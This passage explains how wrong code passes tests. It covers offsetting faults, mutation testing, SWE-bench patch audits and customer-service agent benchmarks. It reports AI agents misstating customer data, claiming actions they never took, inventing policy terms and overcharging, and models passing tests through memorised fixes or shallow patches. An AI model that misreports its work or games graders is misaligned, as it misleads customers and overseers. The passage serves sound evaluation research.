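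Suppose half of all inputs cause a faulty line to run, a fifth of those runs corrupt the program's state, and 30% of those corrupted states affect the output. A random test then exposes the fault with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. Twenty such tests would all miss it 54% of the time.

Researchers have used several overlapping terms for such faults, which Jahangirova and colleagues reduce to two. *Coincidental correctness* occurs when a fault runs and the output is still right. *Failed error propagation*, which corresponds to an absorbed error, is the narrower case in which the fault also corrupts the program's state. The median of 3, 3 and 5 is coincidentally correct, but it isn't a case of failed error propagation because every value in that run is right. Similarly, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 58 − 23 right because each digit of 58 is larger than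 the one below it.

### Real faults in Java programs

Jahangirova and colleagues measured failed error propagation in Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs, each with its fix, from six open-source Java projects. They used the 386 bugs whose fixes change a method (Java's term for a function) or the code that creates an object. They adapted a test generator, aiming for about 1,000 different runs of each bug's faulty lines.

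They then ran the faulty and fixed versions on the same inputs and compared the variables at matching points. Because line numbers shift when a fix adds or deletes a line, they found these points by representing both versions as trees of statements and expressions and computing the smallest set of insertions, deletions and changes that turns one tree into the other. If a fix inserted a line between two existing ones, they compared the states just before the next line that both versions share. They counted a difference as failed error propagation if it appeared at one of the matching points but was gone when the method finished.

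The generator produced tests for 329 methods, which gave 258,372 runs. In 53.8% of the runs, the fault had an effect visible outside the method. In the rest, the researchers found no difference in the state, so the rate of failed error propagation was 0%.

The fixes explain much of this. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed a return statement or added a condition under which the method immediately returns or reports an error. When a method returns a wrong value immediately, no later step in the method can erase it.

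The comparison may have missed some cases because the researchers left out all points inside loops. One of their examples is a statistics function that should square each number and divide the square by a weight before adding it to a total. The faulty version multiplies by the weight instead. Jahangirova and colleagues say that a wrong total always reaches the output, but the total can become right again before the loop ends. If there are two numbers, both 1, with weights 2 and 1/2, the faulty function adds 2 and then 1/2, the correct one adds 1/2 and then 2, and both return 2.5. The faulty line runs twice and produces two wrong values that offset each other, as the two Jacobi symbols did.

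The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,125 artificial faults that a program had created by making small changes, such as replacing one operator with another. In 3.7% of runs, the infection disappeared before it left the method.

Finally, they tested a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which reads a JavaScript file and writes a shorter version. They ran the faulty and fixed versions of the compiler on thousands of files from popular projects and compared the complete output files. The faulty code ran for only 22 of the compiler's 132 bugs, in 528 runs altogether. The output was wrong in 80.3% of these runs, and in 60 runs (11.4%) the program's state was wrong but the output was right.

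The 11.4% is a rough figure because all 60 runs came from four bugs, and 41 came from a single one. Without that bug, the rate is 19 in 328, or 5.8%. In eight of the 60 runs, the infection disappeared inside the faulty method. The generator had failed to produce tests for that method, so the true rate for single methods is low but not zero.

### Why estimates range from 0% to 78%

Jahangirova and colleagues also collected earlier estimates. The table compares some of them with their own results in the last three rows.

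| Faults | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 real faults in one C program | State wrong, output right | 78% |
| 38 real faults in one C program | Fault ran, output right | 54% |
| 148 planted faults in ten small programs | Fault ran, output right | 56% |
| The same 148 planted faults | State wrong, output right | 16% |
| 137 artificial faults in Java | State wrong, output right | 43% |
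| 1,125 artificial faults in single Java methods | State wrong, output right | 3.7% |
| Real faults in 329 single Java methods | State wrong, output right | 0% |
| 22 real faults in a whole Java program | State wrong, output right | 11.4% |

Changing the definition alone lowers the rate for the 148 planted faults from 56% to 16%. The rate also depends on which faults are chosen. Abou Assi and colleagues report that 41 of the 148 faulty versions had no test in which an infection disappeared, while in one version this happened in 99.3% of the tests. With only 12 faults in one program of about 1,000 lines, a few faults with rates that high could produce a figure like 78%. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest that the programming language may also affect the rate, because Java encourages small methods, which have few steps in which an infection could disappear.

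The level of testing probably matters most. Abou Assi and colleagues studied the same Defects4J bugs but used the tests the projects' developers had written. For every failing test, they found 38.1 passing tests in which the bug had infected the state. So only about one in 39 tests with an infected state failed, compared with 88% of infected runs in the Closure experiment.

Part of this gap must come from the last condition, that the test checks what changed. The Closure experiment compared complete output files, whereas a developer's test usually checks a few values and may run a faulty line while testing something else. The length of the path to the output also matters. Abou Assi and colleagues found more of these passing tests among those that run many methods. In two other Java programs, JTidy and NanoXML, they checked the state right after the fault and right before the faulty function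 returned. Every infection that disappeared did so after the function had returned.

### A program with two offsetting faults

Each program so far has had one fault, but the following Python function has two. It should charge 2 per kilometre, or half that for children under 12.

```python
def fare(age, km):
    child = age > 12
    full = 2 * km
    if not child: return full / 2
    return full
```

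Line 2 should be `age < 12`, and line 4 should be `if child`. For a 30-year-old, line 2 wrongly sets `child` to true, but line 4 reverses the test, so the function charges the full fare. For an eight-year-old, line 2 wrongly sets `child` to false, and line 4 again corrects the result. Only a 12-year-old pays the wrong fare. The table shows what each version charges for 10 kilometres.

| Version | Age 8 | Age 12 | Age 30 |
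|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Both faults | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only line 2 repaired | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only line 4 repaired | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Repairing either line alone makes the fares for ages 8 and 30 wrong, so by the single-repair test the two faults offset each other at those ages.

### How often two faults hide each other

Software testers have studied such combinations for decades because of *mutation testing*, a way to find gaps in a set of tests. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing + with −, to create a *mutant*, then runs the tests on it. If no test fails, the tests have missed a fault that they perhaps should have caught. Google shows developers the mutants that their tests miss. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants from Google and found that developers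 wrote more tests as a result. Past bug fixes suggested that such tests could have prevented some real faults.

Testers normally plant one fault at a time because there are too many combinations. A thousand single faults form 499,500 pairs. Testers therefore rely on the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests which catch all simple faults will also catch most combinations of them. To check this hypothesis, researchers build *higher-order mutants*, which contain two or more changes.

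Jefferson Offutt's experiments, published in 1992, supported the hypothesis. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce report in *The Theory of Composite Faults* that, in Offutt's work and earlier work by Lipton, tests for single faults caught up to 99% of all pairs and 99% of a sample of triples. No test can catch a pair that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Oh, Lee and Yoo (2021) report in *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* that Offutt found unchanged behaviour in about 10% of single mutants but only about 1% of pairs.

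Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016) counted such cases more directly in *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*. They built 10,153 random pairs of faults in 17 Java projects, with both faults in the same class (a unit of code that groups related methods). For 71 pairs, or 0.7%, every test passed even though the tests had caught at least one of the two faults on its own. For combinations of eight faults, the share was 0.2%, presumably because all the faults that the tests can catch must go undetected at once. The highest rate for pairs was 6 out of 26, in a project with very small classes where the two faults directly affected each other.

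Gopinath and colleagues explain with a simple model why masking is rare. Suppose a program applies a function *g* and then a function *h*, and each contains a fault. On some input, the fault in *g* passes a wrong value to *h*. The fault in *h* masks it only if the faulty *h* turns this wrong value into the output that the correct program would have given. If *h* has *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs, there are *n*ᵐ functions that could take its place. Fixing the output for one input leaves *n*ᵐ⁻¹ of them. If all are equally likely, the probability of masking is therefore

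*n*ᵐ⁻¹/*n*ᵐ = 1/*n*.

For a given distance, `fare` has only two possible outputs, so the probability is one half.

Wah's earlier theory predicted that masking becomes more common as programs grow, but in the newer model the average rate stays at 1/*n*. Both theories assume that a faulty function could be any function, but most programming mistakes are small. Gopinath and colleagues argue that small mistakes make masking even less likely, because an almost correct *h* will usually treat the wrong value as the correct *h* would. The second fault in `fare` is an exception, since it is only one word but reverses every decision.

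They tested the theory with more realistic faults. In 25 Java projects, they created faults by undoing past code changes one at a time and keeping the reversals that made current tests fail. They combined these faults into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that failed with one of the faults alone also failed with both. In one project, they combined up to 64 faults, and the figure was still 99%.

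These percentages are slopes of fitted lines, so fault pairs that fail many tests dominate them. In one small project with at most ten pairs, an average of 4.8 tests failed when the faults were separate, and 3.2 of those passed when both faults were present. Most random pairs are also in unrelated parts of a project, where neither fault can affect the other. The 99.9% is therefore weak evidence about two faults in the same calculation.

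### The wrong values have to meet

Oh and colleagues argue that one fault can mask another only if the value from the first faulty line flows into the second. In `fare`, the wrong value of `child` goes from line 2 to line 4, where the second fault, a misplaced `not`, reverses it. If line 4 didn't use `child`, the second fault couldn't correct the error.

The first fault need not affect the second for the two to cancel, but a later step must then combine their effects. For example, if a program makes the price of an order 1 too high and the postage 1 too low, the total is right, although neither faulty line uses the other's result.

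Oh and colleagues estimated the direct influence between each pair of places in two small C programs, defined as how often changing the value at one place changes the value at the other. They then planted two faults at a time and looked for fault pairs that are especially hard to catch, where any test that fails on the pair also fails on each fault alone. The tenth of connected places with the strongest influence produced 74% of these hard-to-catch pairs in one program and 41% in the other, but only about 2.5% of the fault pairs planted there were hard to catch.

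A pair can meet this definition without any masking. In *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues examined 44,920 such pairs in nine Java systems. In 43% of them, every test that caught the pair had run only one of the two faults. In their example, the first fault makes a program that classifies triangles set a counter to −1 instead of 1. The program then never reaches the expression that contains the second fault, so the test fails because of the first fault alone.

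Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, also counted a stricter kind of higher-order mutant, in which at least one test fails on each fault alone but passes on the combination. For a pair of faults, this is the single-repair test. Both faults must have run when the test passed, because if only one had run, the test would have failed as it does with that fault alone.

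Wong and colleagues searched several programs for these combinations. In one program of about 7,500 lines, 1,941 single changes form nearly 1.9 million pairs, and they found 281 combinations of two or more changes. Most of the combinations they found across the programs lay within one method or class. The count leaves out some offsetting faults, because a combination qualifies only if every test that fails on it also fails on each of its faults alone. The faults in `fare` do not qualify, because the test for age 12 fails with both faults but passes with only the fault in line 2.

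### When a repair makes passing tests fail

Suppose a developer hears that 12-year-olds are paying too little, finds the misplaced `not` in line 4 and removes it. The fare for 12-year-olds is now right, but the tests for ages 8 and 30, which used to pass, now fail. The developer may think the repair was a mistake and undo it, even though it is correct. It would be better to check the values that reach the repaired line, because one of them may have been wrong all along.

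If a test fails on one fault alone but passes on the pair, it will start to fail as soon as a developer repairs the other fault. In the experiment with undone changes, such tests were very rare in most of the 25 projects, but in the small project with 4.8 failing tests, they made up two-thirds of the failing tests.

Offsetting faults are probably more common among the faults left in tested software than among random faults, because testing removes many of the others. Suppose 70 of 10,000 pairs of faults are fully masked, close to the rate that Parsai and colleagues found, and tests catch 95% of the rest. About 500 unmasked pairs remain alongside the 70 masked ones, so the masked share rises from 0.7% to 12%.

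Offsetting faults can also cause bug-finding tools to mark the wrong lines. A common method marks the lines that run mostly in failing tests. In a small example from Wong and colleagues, this method located each of two faults when only that fault was present. With both present, fewer tests failed, and the method marked a correct line as the most suspicious and missed both faulty ones.

A single absorbed fault creates a similar hazard. Abou Assi and colleagues point out that it may surface after an unrelated change, such as when a developer removes the step that erased the wrong value.

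### Where to check for wrong values

A programmer can check a value in the middle of a calculation with an *assertion*, a line that reports an error if a stated condition is false. An assertion after line 2 of `fare` could require that `child` be true exactly when the age is below 12. It would fail at every age except 12, the only age at which the fare is wrong. Checking both `child` and the fare would therefore expose a fault at any age.

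Programmers can't check every value, so they have to choose where to put assertions. For tests of a single method, Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking the return value and any other effects visible from outside, because they found no infection that these checks would miss. For tests of a whole system, they recommend checking intermediate results as well. They also suggest testing subsystems separately before combining them. In JTidy and NanoXML, a check at the end of each faulty function would have caught every infection that later disappeared, which supports this advice.

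The advice for single methods has limits. Jahangirova and colleagues studied only one fault at a time, but `fare` has two, and tests that check only its output would miss both unless they included a 12-year-old. Functions in other languages may be longer, which gives a wrong value more chances to disappear. Checking the output also works only if the check can detect any wrong result.

Checking intermediate results in a real system would also catch less than one would expect from the 11.4%, because the researchers could compare every state with that of the fixed program, whereas a developer has to know independently what the right value is. In 1994, Voas and Keith Miller proposed, as a compromise, placing assertions only where an analysis with simulated faults predicts that wrong values rarely reach the output. But in the Java experiments, artificial faults disappeared inside methods far more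 often than real ones, so Jahangirova and colleagues advise against using artificial faults to decide where to put checks.

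## AI-written code that passes its tests and is wrong

Much of the evidence on wrong code that passes its tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported issue with the developers' fix for it. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It then writes a *patch*, or change to the code, without seeing the tests.

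The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Those that failed on the old code check that the patch resolves the issue, and those that already passed check that it breaks nothing else. The patch counts as correct if every test passes. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for unfair tests.

A wrong patch can pass because no test triggers the faulty behaviour, or because a test triggers it but something hides the effect. Later code may erase the wrong value (failed error propagation), or the test may not check the part of the output that is wrong. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a tool that generates graders for agent tasks, and the paper's appendix audits existing graders. One of these scores a list of genes by counting only the correct ones, so adding wrong genes does not lower the score. The audit also covered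 66 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and in 6 of them the tests accepted a corrupted output.

Wrong code can pass because no test triggers the faulty behaviour, or because something goes wrong during a test but the effect is hidden. Only the second case resembles offsetting errors. Published rates combine the two, but most of the examples that researchers describe are of the first kind. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the developers' fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that leave out this conversion but passed because the original test used a password that was already text. The test runs the faulty line, but the line produces the right value, so this is coincidental correctness.

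A patch can also create offsetting faults. Suppose a shop's order page shows one item too many because the function that counts the items starts at one. A patch that subtracts one on the order page corrects the page and passes its test, but leaves the function wrong. If a developer later corrects the function, the page will show one item too few. The audits below do not count such patches separately.

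### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studies 877 passing patches that three AI tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

To find faults that even the full set of tests misses, they built PatchDiff, which looks for cases where a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix:

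1. PatchDiff traces how the developers' tests reach the changed code, and selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares the two patches and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model tries to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

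PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify how the program should behave.

From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which raises the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate counts only the patches they were sure were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the estimate would be 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

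Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the program failed to create a point when a certain option was off, because it wrongly treated the coordinates as imaginary. The AI tool's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the option is off, so the program now also accepts coordinates that really are imaginary. PatchDiff exposed the fault by testing an imaginary coordinate. Six other patches fixed the issue only partly. Two contained programming errors, such as a reference to an undefined type of exception, which went unnoticed because no test ran the faulty branch.

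### Using wrong patches to write better tests

Yu and colleagues wrote new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
2. It loosens any new test that depends on incidental details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program *slices* the code, which means that it finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has run.
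4. GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task that should be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. This is a form of mutation testing with more realistic faults.
5. Three AI judgements decide by majority whether each of these patches is really wrong or equivalent to the developers' fix. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

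In one task, a file format marks missing values with "NO" in any mix of uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts only "NO" and "no", and it passed because the tests used no other spelling. It would fail a test that used "No".

The researchers then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. On average, the 30 scores fell by 14.6 points.

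The tests from the first two steps rejected at least one passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number of tasks only to 198, but adding tests aimed at the wrong patches raised it to 251. Most of the later improvement came from checking behaviour more closely rather than from running more code. Yu and colleagues call what the last step exposes "semantic blind spots". The term covers both hidden effects and cases like the password, where the faulty line gave the right value for every input tested.

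### Tests that reject correct patches

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass, if the set of patches stays the same. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the new tests are better, because they may be rejecting correct patches that differ from the developers' fix.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that were too specific. In one task, the issue required only that a program stop crashing when it displays certain data. The developers' fix also limited the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required the same limit. The researchers corrected or removed such tests before calculating the results above. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks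 with overly specific tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

If these 53 tasks keep only their original tests, rejected patches fall from 2,184 to 1,683. So nearly a quarter of the rejections come from about a tenth of the tasks, those whose new tests had to be corrected by hand. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so the 19.8% figure has no measured error rate.

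The original tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the issue did not mention. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue.

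OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory. A model that remembers the developers' fix can pass a test that a good programmer would fail.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to a review by AI agents and a researcher, and in 9.4% according to engineers.

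However, the new tests from Yu and colleagues rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests in 97 of 150 tasks from the same benchmark. The team sampled only tasks that an agent had solved, and counted a task if even one of up to 13 patches failed. OpenAI counted a task only if weak tests were its main problem.

### Checking for both kinds of mistake

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, looking for wrong patches that pass the tests and correct patches that fail them. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script confirmed the fault. The script had to give the same output with the original code and with the developers' fix, but a different output with the patch.

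This rule catches patches that break something that used to work, but not incomplete fixes. Even so, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a small model were counted as wrong, and the AI models did not agree that another 37.3% were correct. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 incorrect and the other 12, so the 26.1% may be somewhat too high.

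AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed each task's issue, then ran the tests on them to find correct patches that fail. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, they found a reasonable fix that failed a test.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on the original tasks and on an audited version with the unfair ones removed or repaired. Training on the audited version raised scores on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. They then added tests to catch wrong patches, keeping a test only if the developers' fix and every patch not judged wrong passed it. These tests caught a quarter of the wrong patches but had no detectable effect on the trained model's scores. Since three-quarters of the wrong patches still earned a reward, the experiment does not show that rewarding them is harmless.

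### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they look at more than whether the tests pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%.

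After adjusting for this, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the programs were wrong. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

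The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a correct patch for only one issue. OpenAI's figure was far higher, at 59.4%, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed, and such tasks are more likely to have unfair tests.

| Study | Passing patches | Result | Protection for correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three tools | About 11% wrong | Inspected a sample by hand and left unclear cases undecided |
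| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% rejected by new tests | Inspected the new tests for every task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from one small model | 26.1% wrong | Required the old code and the developers' fix to agree |
| METR | 265 from five models | About half not acceptable | Had maintainers review human patches too |

### When the test contains the same mistake

An error in the code and an error in the test can offset each other. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task in which the developers implemented "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", and their tests expected the same wrong results. For example, 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the program should return true, but the test expects false. A patch therefore passes if it repeats the developers' mistake and fails if it is correct.

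This can also happen when an AI model writes the tests. Coding agents often write their own tests because they cannot see the benchmark's. If a model misreads the issue, its patch and test may both follow the misreading, and the test will pass.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks that compared AI-written tests with a benchmark's hidden tests. Among the first patches that passed the AI-written tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the AI-written tests, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. The figures do not separate cases where the code and tests misread the task in the same way from cases where the tests were too weak.

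### Right outputs from a wrong account of the execution

Researchers also ask models to predict a program's output without running it. The model typically describes the execution, including the value of each variable, before giving the output. A correct output after an incorrect description is the closest parallel in code to offsetting errors in a trace. It is easier to detect than in mathematics because a researcher can run the program and record the true values.

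If a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If a model writes that the intermediate value is 7 and the output is 8, its intermediate value does not support its answer, because doubling 7 gives 14. The model may have made a second error that cancelled the first, or it may have found the output some other way.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses this function to illustrate an experiment on whether the answer depends on the written account. The researchers change the 4 in a correct account to a 7 and let the model write only the final output. If it writes 14, it followed the account, and if it writes 8, it did not. The single-repair test would instead correct one value in a wrong account that had led to the right output.

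Other studies compare a model's answers about different stages of the same program run. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) has a model predict whether a given line runs, what values the variables have, which path the program takes and what it returns. It counts the answers as inconsistent if the model gets an earlier question wrong and a later one right.

In *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand (2025) check whether a language model's account of a program's execution is *coherent*, meaning that it follows the ordinary logic of running a program even if some values are wrong. An account that gives *x* as 3 and then enters a branch that runs only when *x* is above 5 is incoherent. They treat a correct output that follows an incoherent account as suspicious, because it may come from a shortcut,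 a hallucination or a leaked answer. Their *CES Leaderboard* lists such cases separately.

A coherent account can still contain an absorbed error. If the function returned only whether the intermediate value is above 2, an account that gave this value as 7 instead of 4 would be coherent and end in the right output. To catch this error, a researcher has to compare the account's values with those from a real run.

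In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models on 371 Python and C++ programs. The best model setting predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer ones, but scored 65.5% and 63.5% on two tasks that required predicting the program's state inside or after a loop. This gap shows that a high score on outputs is poor evidence that a model can follow a program's execution. Because outputs and states were tested in separate tasks, the results do not show how many correct outputs came with a wrong account of the execution.

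*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) looks for errors only when the output is wrong, so it misses these cases. *CoRE*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, also tests models on intermediate states and checks whether their predictions are consistent across different programs that do the same thing. A model that relies on a familiar program's appearance may fail when the code looks different.

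### Proofs that cover every input

Tests cover only the inputs someone chose. *Formal verification* instead proves that a program has a stated property for every input within stated bounds, and another program checks the proof. For example, a proof can show that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Experts can spend years writing such proofs by hand. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

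A proof covers only the property that someone stated. The function `fare`, with its two offsetting faults, charges 12-year-olds the wrong price, so no valid proof could show that it always charges the right one. But someone could prove that it never causes a memory error without fixing either fault.

If two faults cancelled for every possible input, the program would always charge the right price, so even a correct proof of that would not reveal the faults. They would matter only if a developer later repaired only one of them or used the wrong intermediate value elsewhere.

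## Agents that reach the right result by a wrong route

A customer asks a shop's AI agent to refund order 1042. The agent refunds order 1024 instead, notices the mistake, reverses the refund and refunds the right order. If the shop's database stores only the current status of each order, it ends up the same as if the agent had made no mistake.

Many agent benchmarks grade only the final state, and strict ones also check it for changes nobody asked for. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a strict benchmark of 507 business tasks. Each task has several checks, all of which the agent must pass. In a task about refunding part of an order, the checks cover the state of the order, the refund, and whether any other customer's or item's record has changed. The agent may reach this state by any route.

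This grader would catch an agent that refunded both orders and reversed neither refund. It would catch the reversed refund only if it had access to a record of each payment, because the current status of order 1024 doesn't show that the order was ever refunded.

A correct final state can hide three kinds of wrong route:

- The agent breaks a rule on the way, for example by making the refund before it has verified the customer's identity.
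- The agent works in a disorderly way and happens to succeed, for example by repeating similar edits to a program until the tests pass.
- The agent does something harmful and later undoes or offsets it, as with order 1024.

The reversed refund is a repaired error, because the agent noticed its mistake and corrected it. If the agent had never noticed, and had later mistakenly charged the owner of order 1024 the same amount, the two errors would offset each other, since correcting only one would leave that customer with too much money or too little.

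### Broken rules in customer service

In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. Four of their checks compare what the agent did, what it told the customer, what its tools returned and what the policy allows. The examples all come from airline runs that got full marks.

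| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | Offering a $100 certificate to a customer who was not eligible |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with the policy | Inventing a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions with the actions | Agreeing to transfer a customer and never making the transfer |
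| Data faithfulness | Reported data with the tools' output | Giving a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that leaves at 11 p.m. |

Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, and Cao and colleagues multiply the results:

gated score = task success × the six checks.

One violation therefore reduces a run's score to zero. The paper calls a run that completes the task but gets a gated score of zero a *corrupt success*.

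| Model and domain | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The last column ranges from 27% to 78%. In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but fell behind on the gated score. The drop from ordinary to gated success was larger when a model had to succeed in all four attempts at a task. GPT-5 succeeded in all four on 58% of the shop tasks, but on only 24% without a violation.

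Few of these violations resemble errors that cancel. In most of the examples, the harm affects something the database does not record. One customer complained about a delayed flight and claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its summary when it transferred the case to a human. The final-state check passed because the agent had looked up the account and changed nothing. The summary seemed to confirm the customer's claim, so the human who read it might have paid compensation that the customer was not due.

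### Mistakes by the judge and the benchmark

A judge can report violations that never happened, so Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had classified as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own airline rate only from 27% to 25%, and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%. The review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it does not show how many violations the judge missed. The judge also saw the benchmark's expected result, and seeing a reference answer can sway a judge's verdict on the steps an agent took.

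Some of the faults were in the benchmark. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a flight because of a family emergency, but the ticket did not qualify. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change its date or add insurance. It then offered a new booking on another day, which the policy allows. The model playing the customer accepted, but its message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking.

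The run got full marks because two faults in the benchmark offset each other. The benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged, and the conversation ended before the agent made a legitimate booking. If only the premature ending had been corrected, the agent would have made the booking and failed the task.

The agent did make a mistake earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer to a human after the customer had refused. But the judge also marked it down for the missing booking, which was not the agent's fault. Cao and colleagues describe such benchmark problems as few, and at least one other run followed the same pattern.

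### How serious the violations are

A gated score treats every violation alike. In one of Mistral's corrupt successes, the agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. In one of Kimi's, the agent told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and did not mention an exception for cabin upgrades. Both runs get zero, although the overcharge is clearly worse. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

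Severity matters even more for the results of AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present in *Willful Disobedience*. A language model first extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and predicts the sequence of tool calls the task should need. Further model calls then compare the run with the rules and the predicted plan, and score each kind of compliance from 0 to 100.

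Sharma and colleagues applied the tool to runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Many of the violations were minor. The agent's instructions prohibited writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and breaches of this rule made up 449 of the 723 violations the tool counted for this model. GPT-4.1 broke the same rule 29 times and o4-mini never did.

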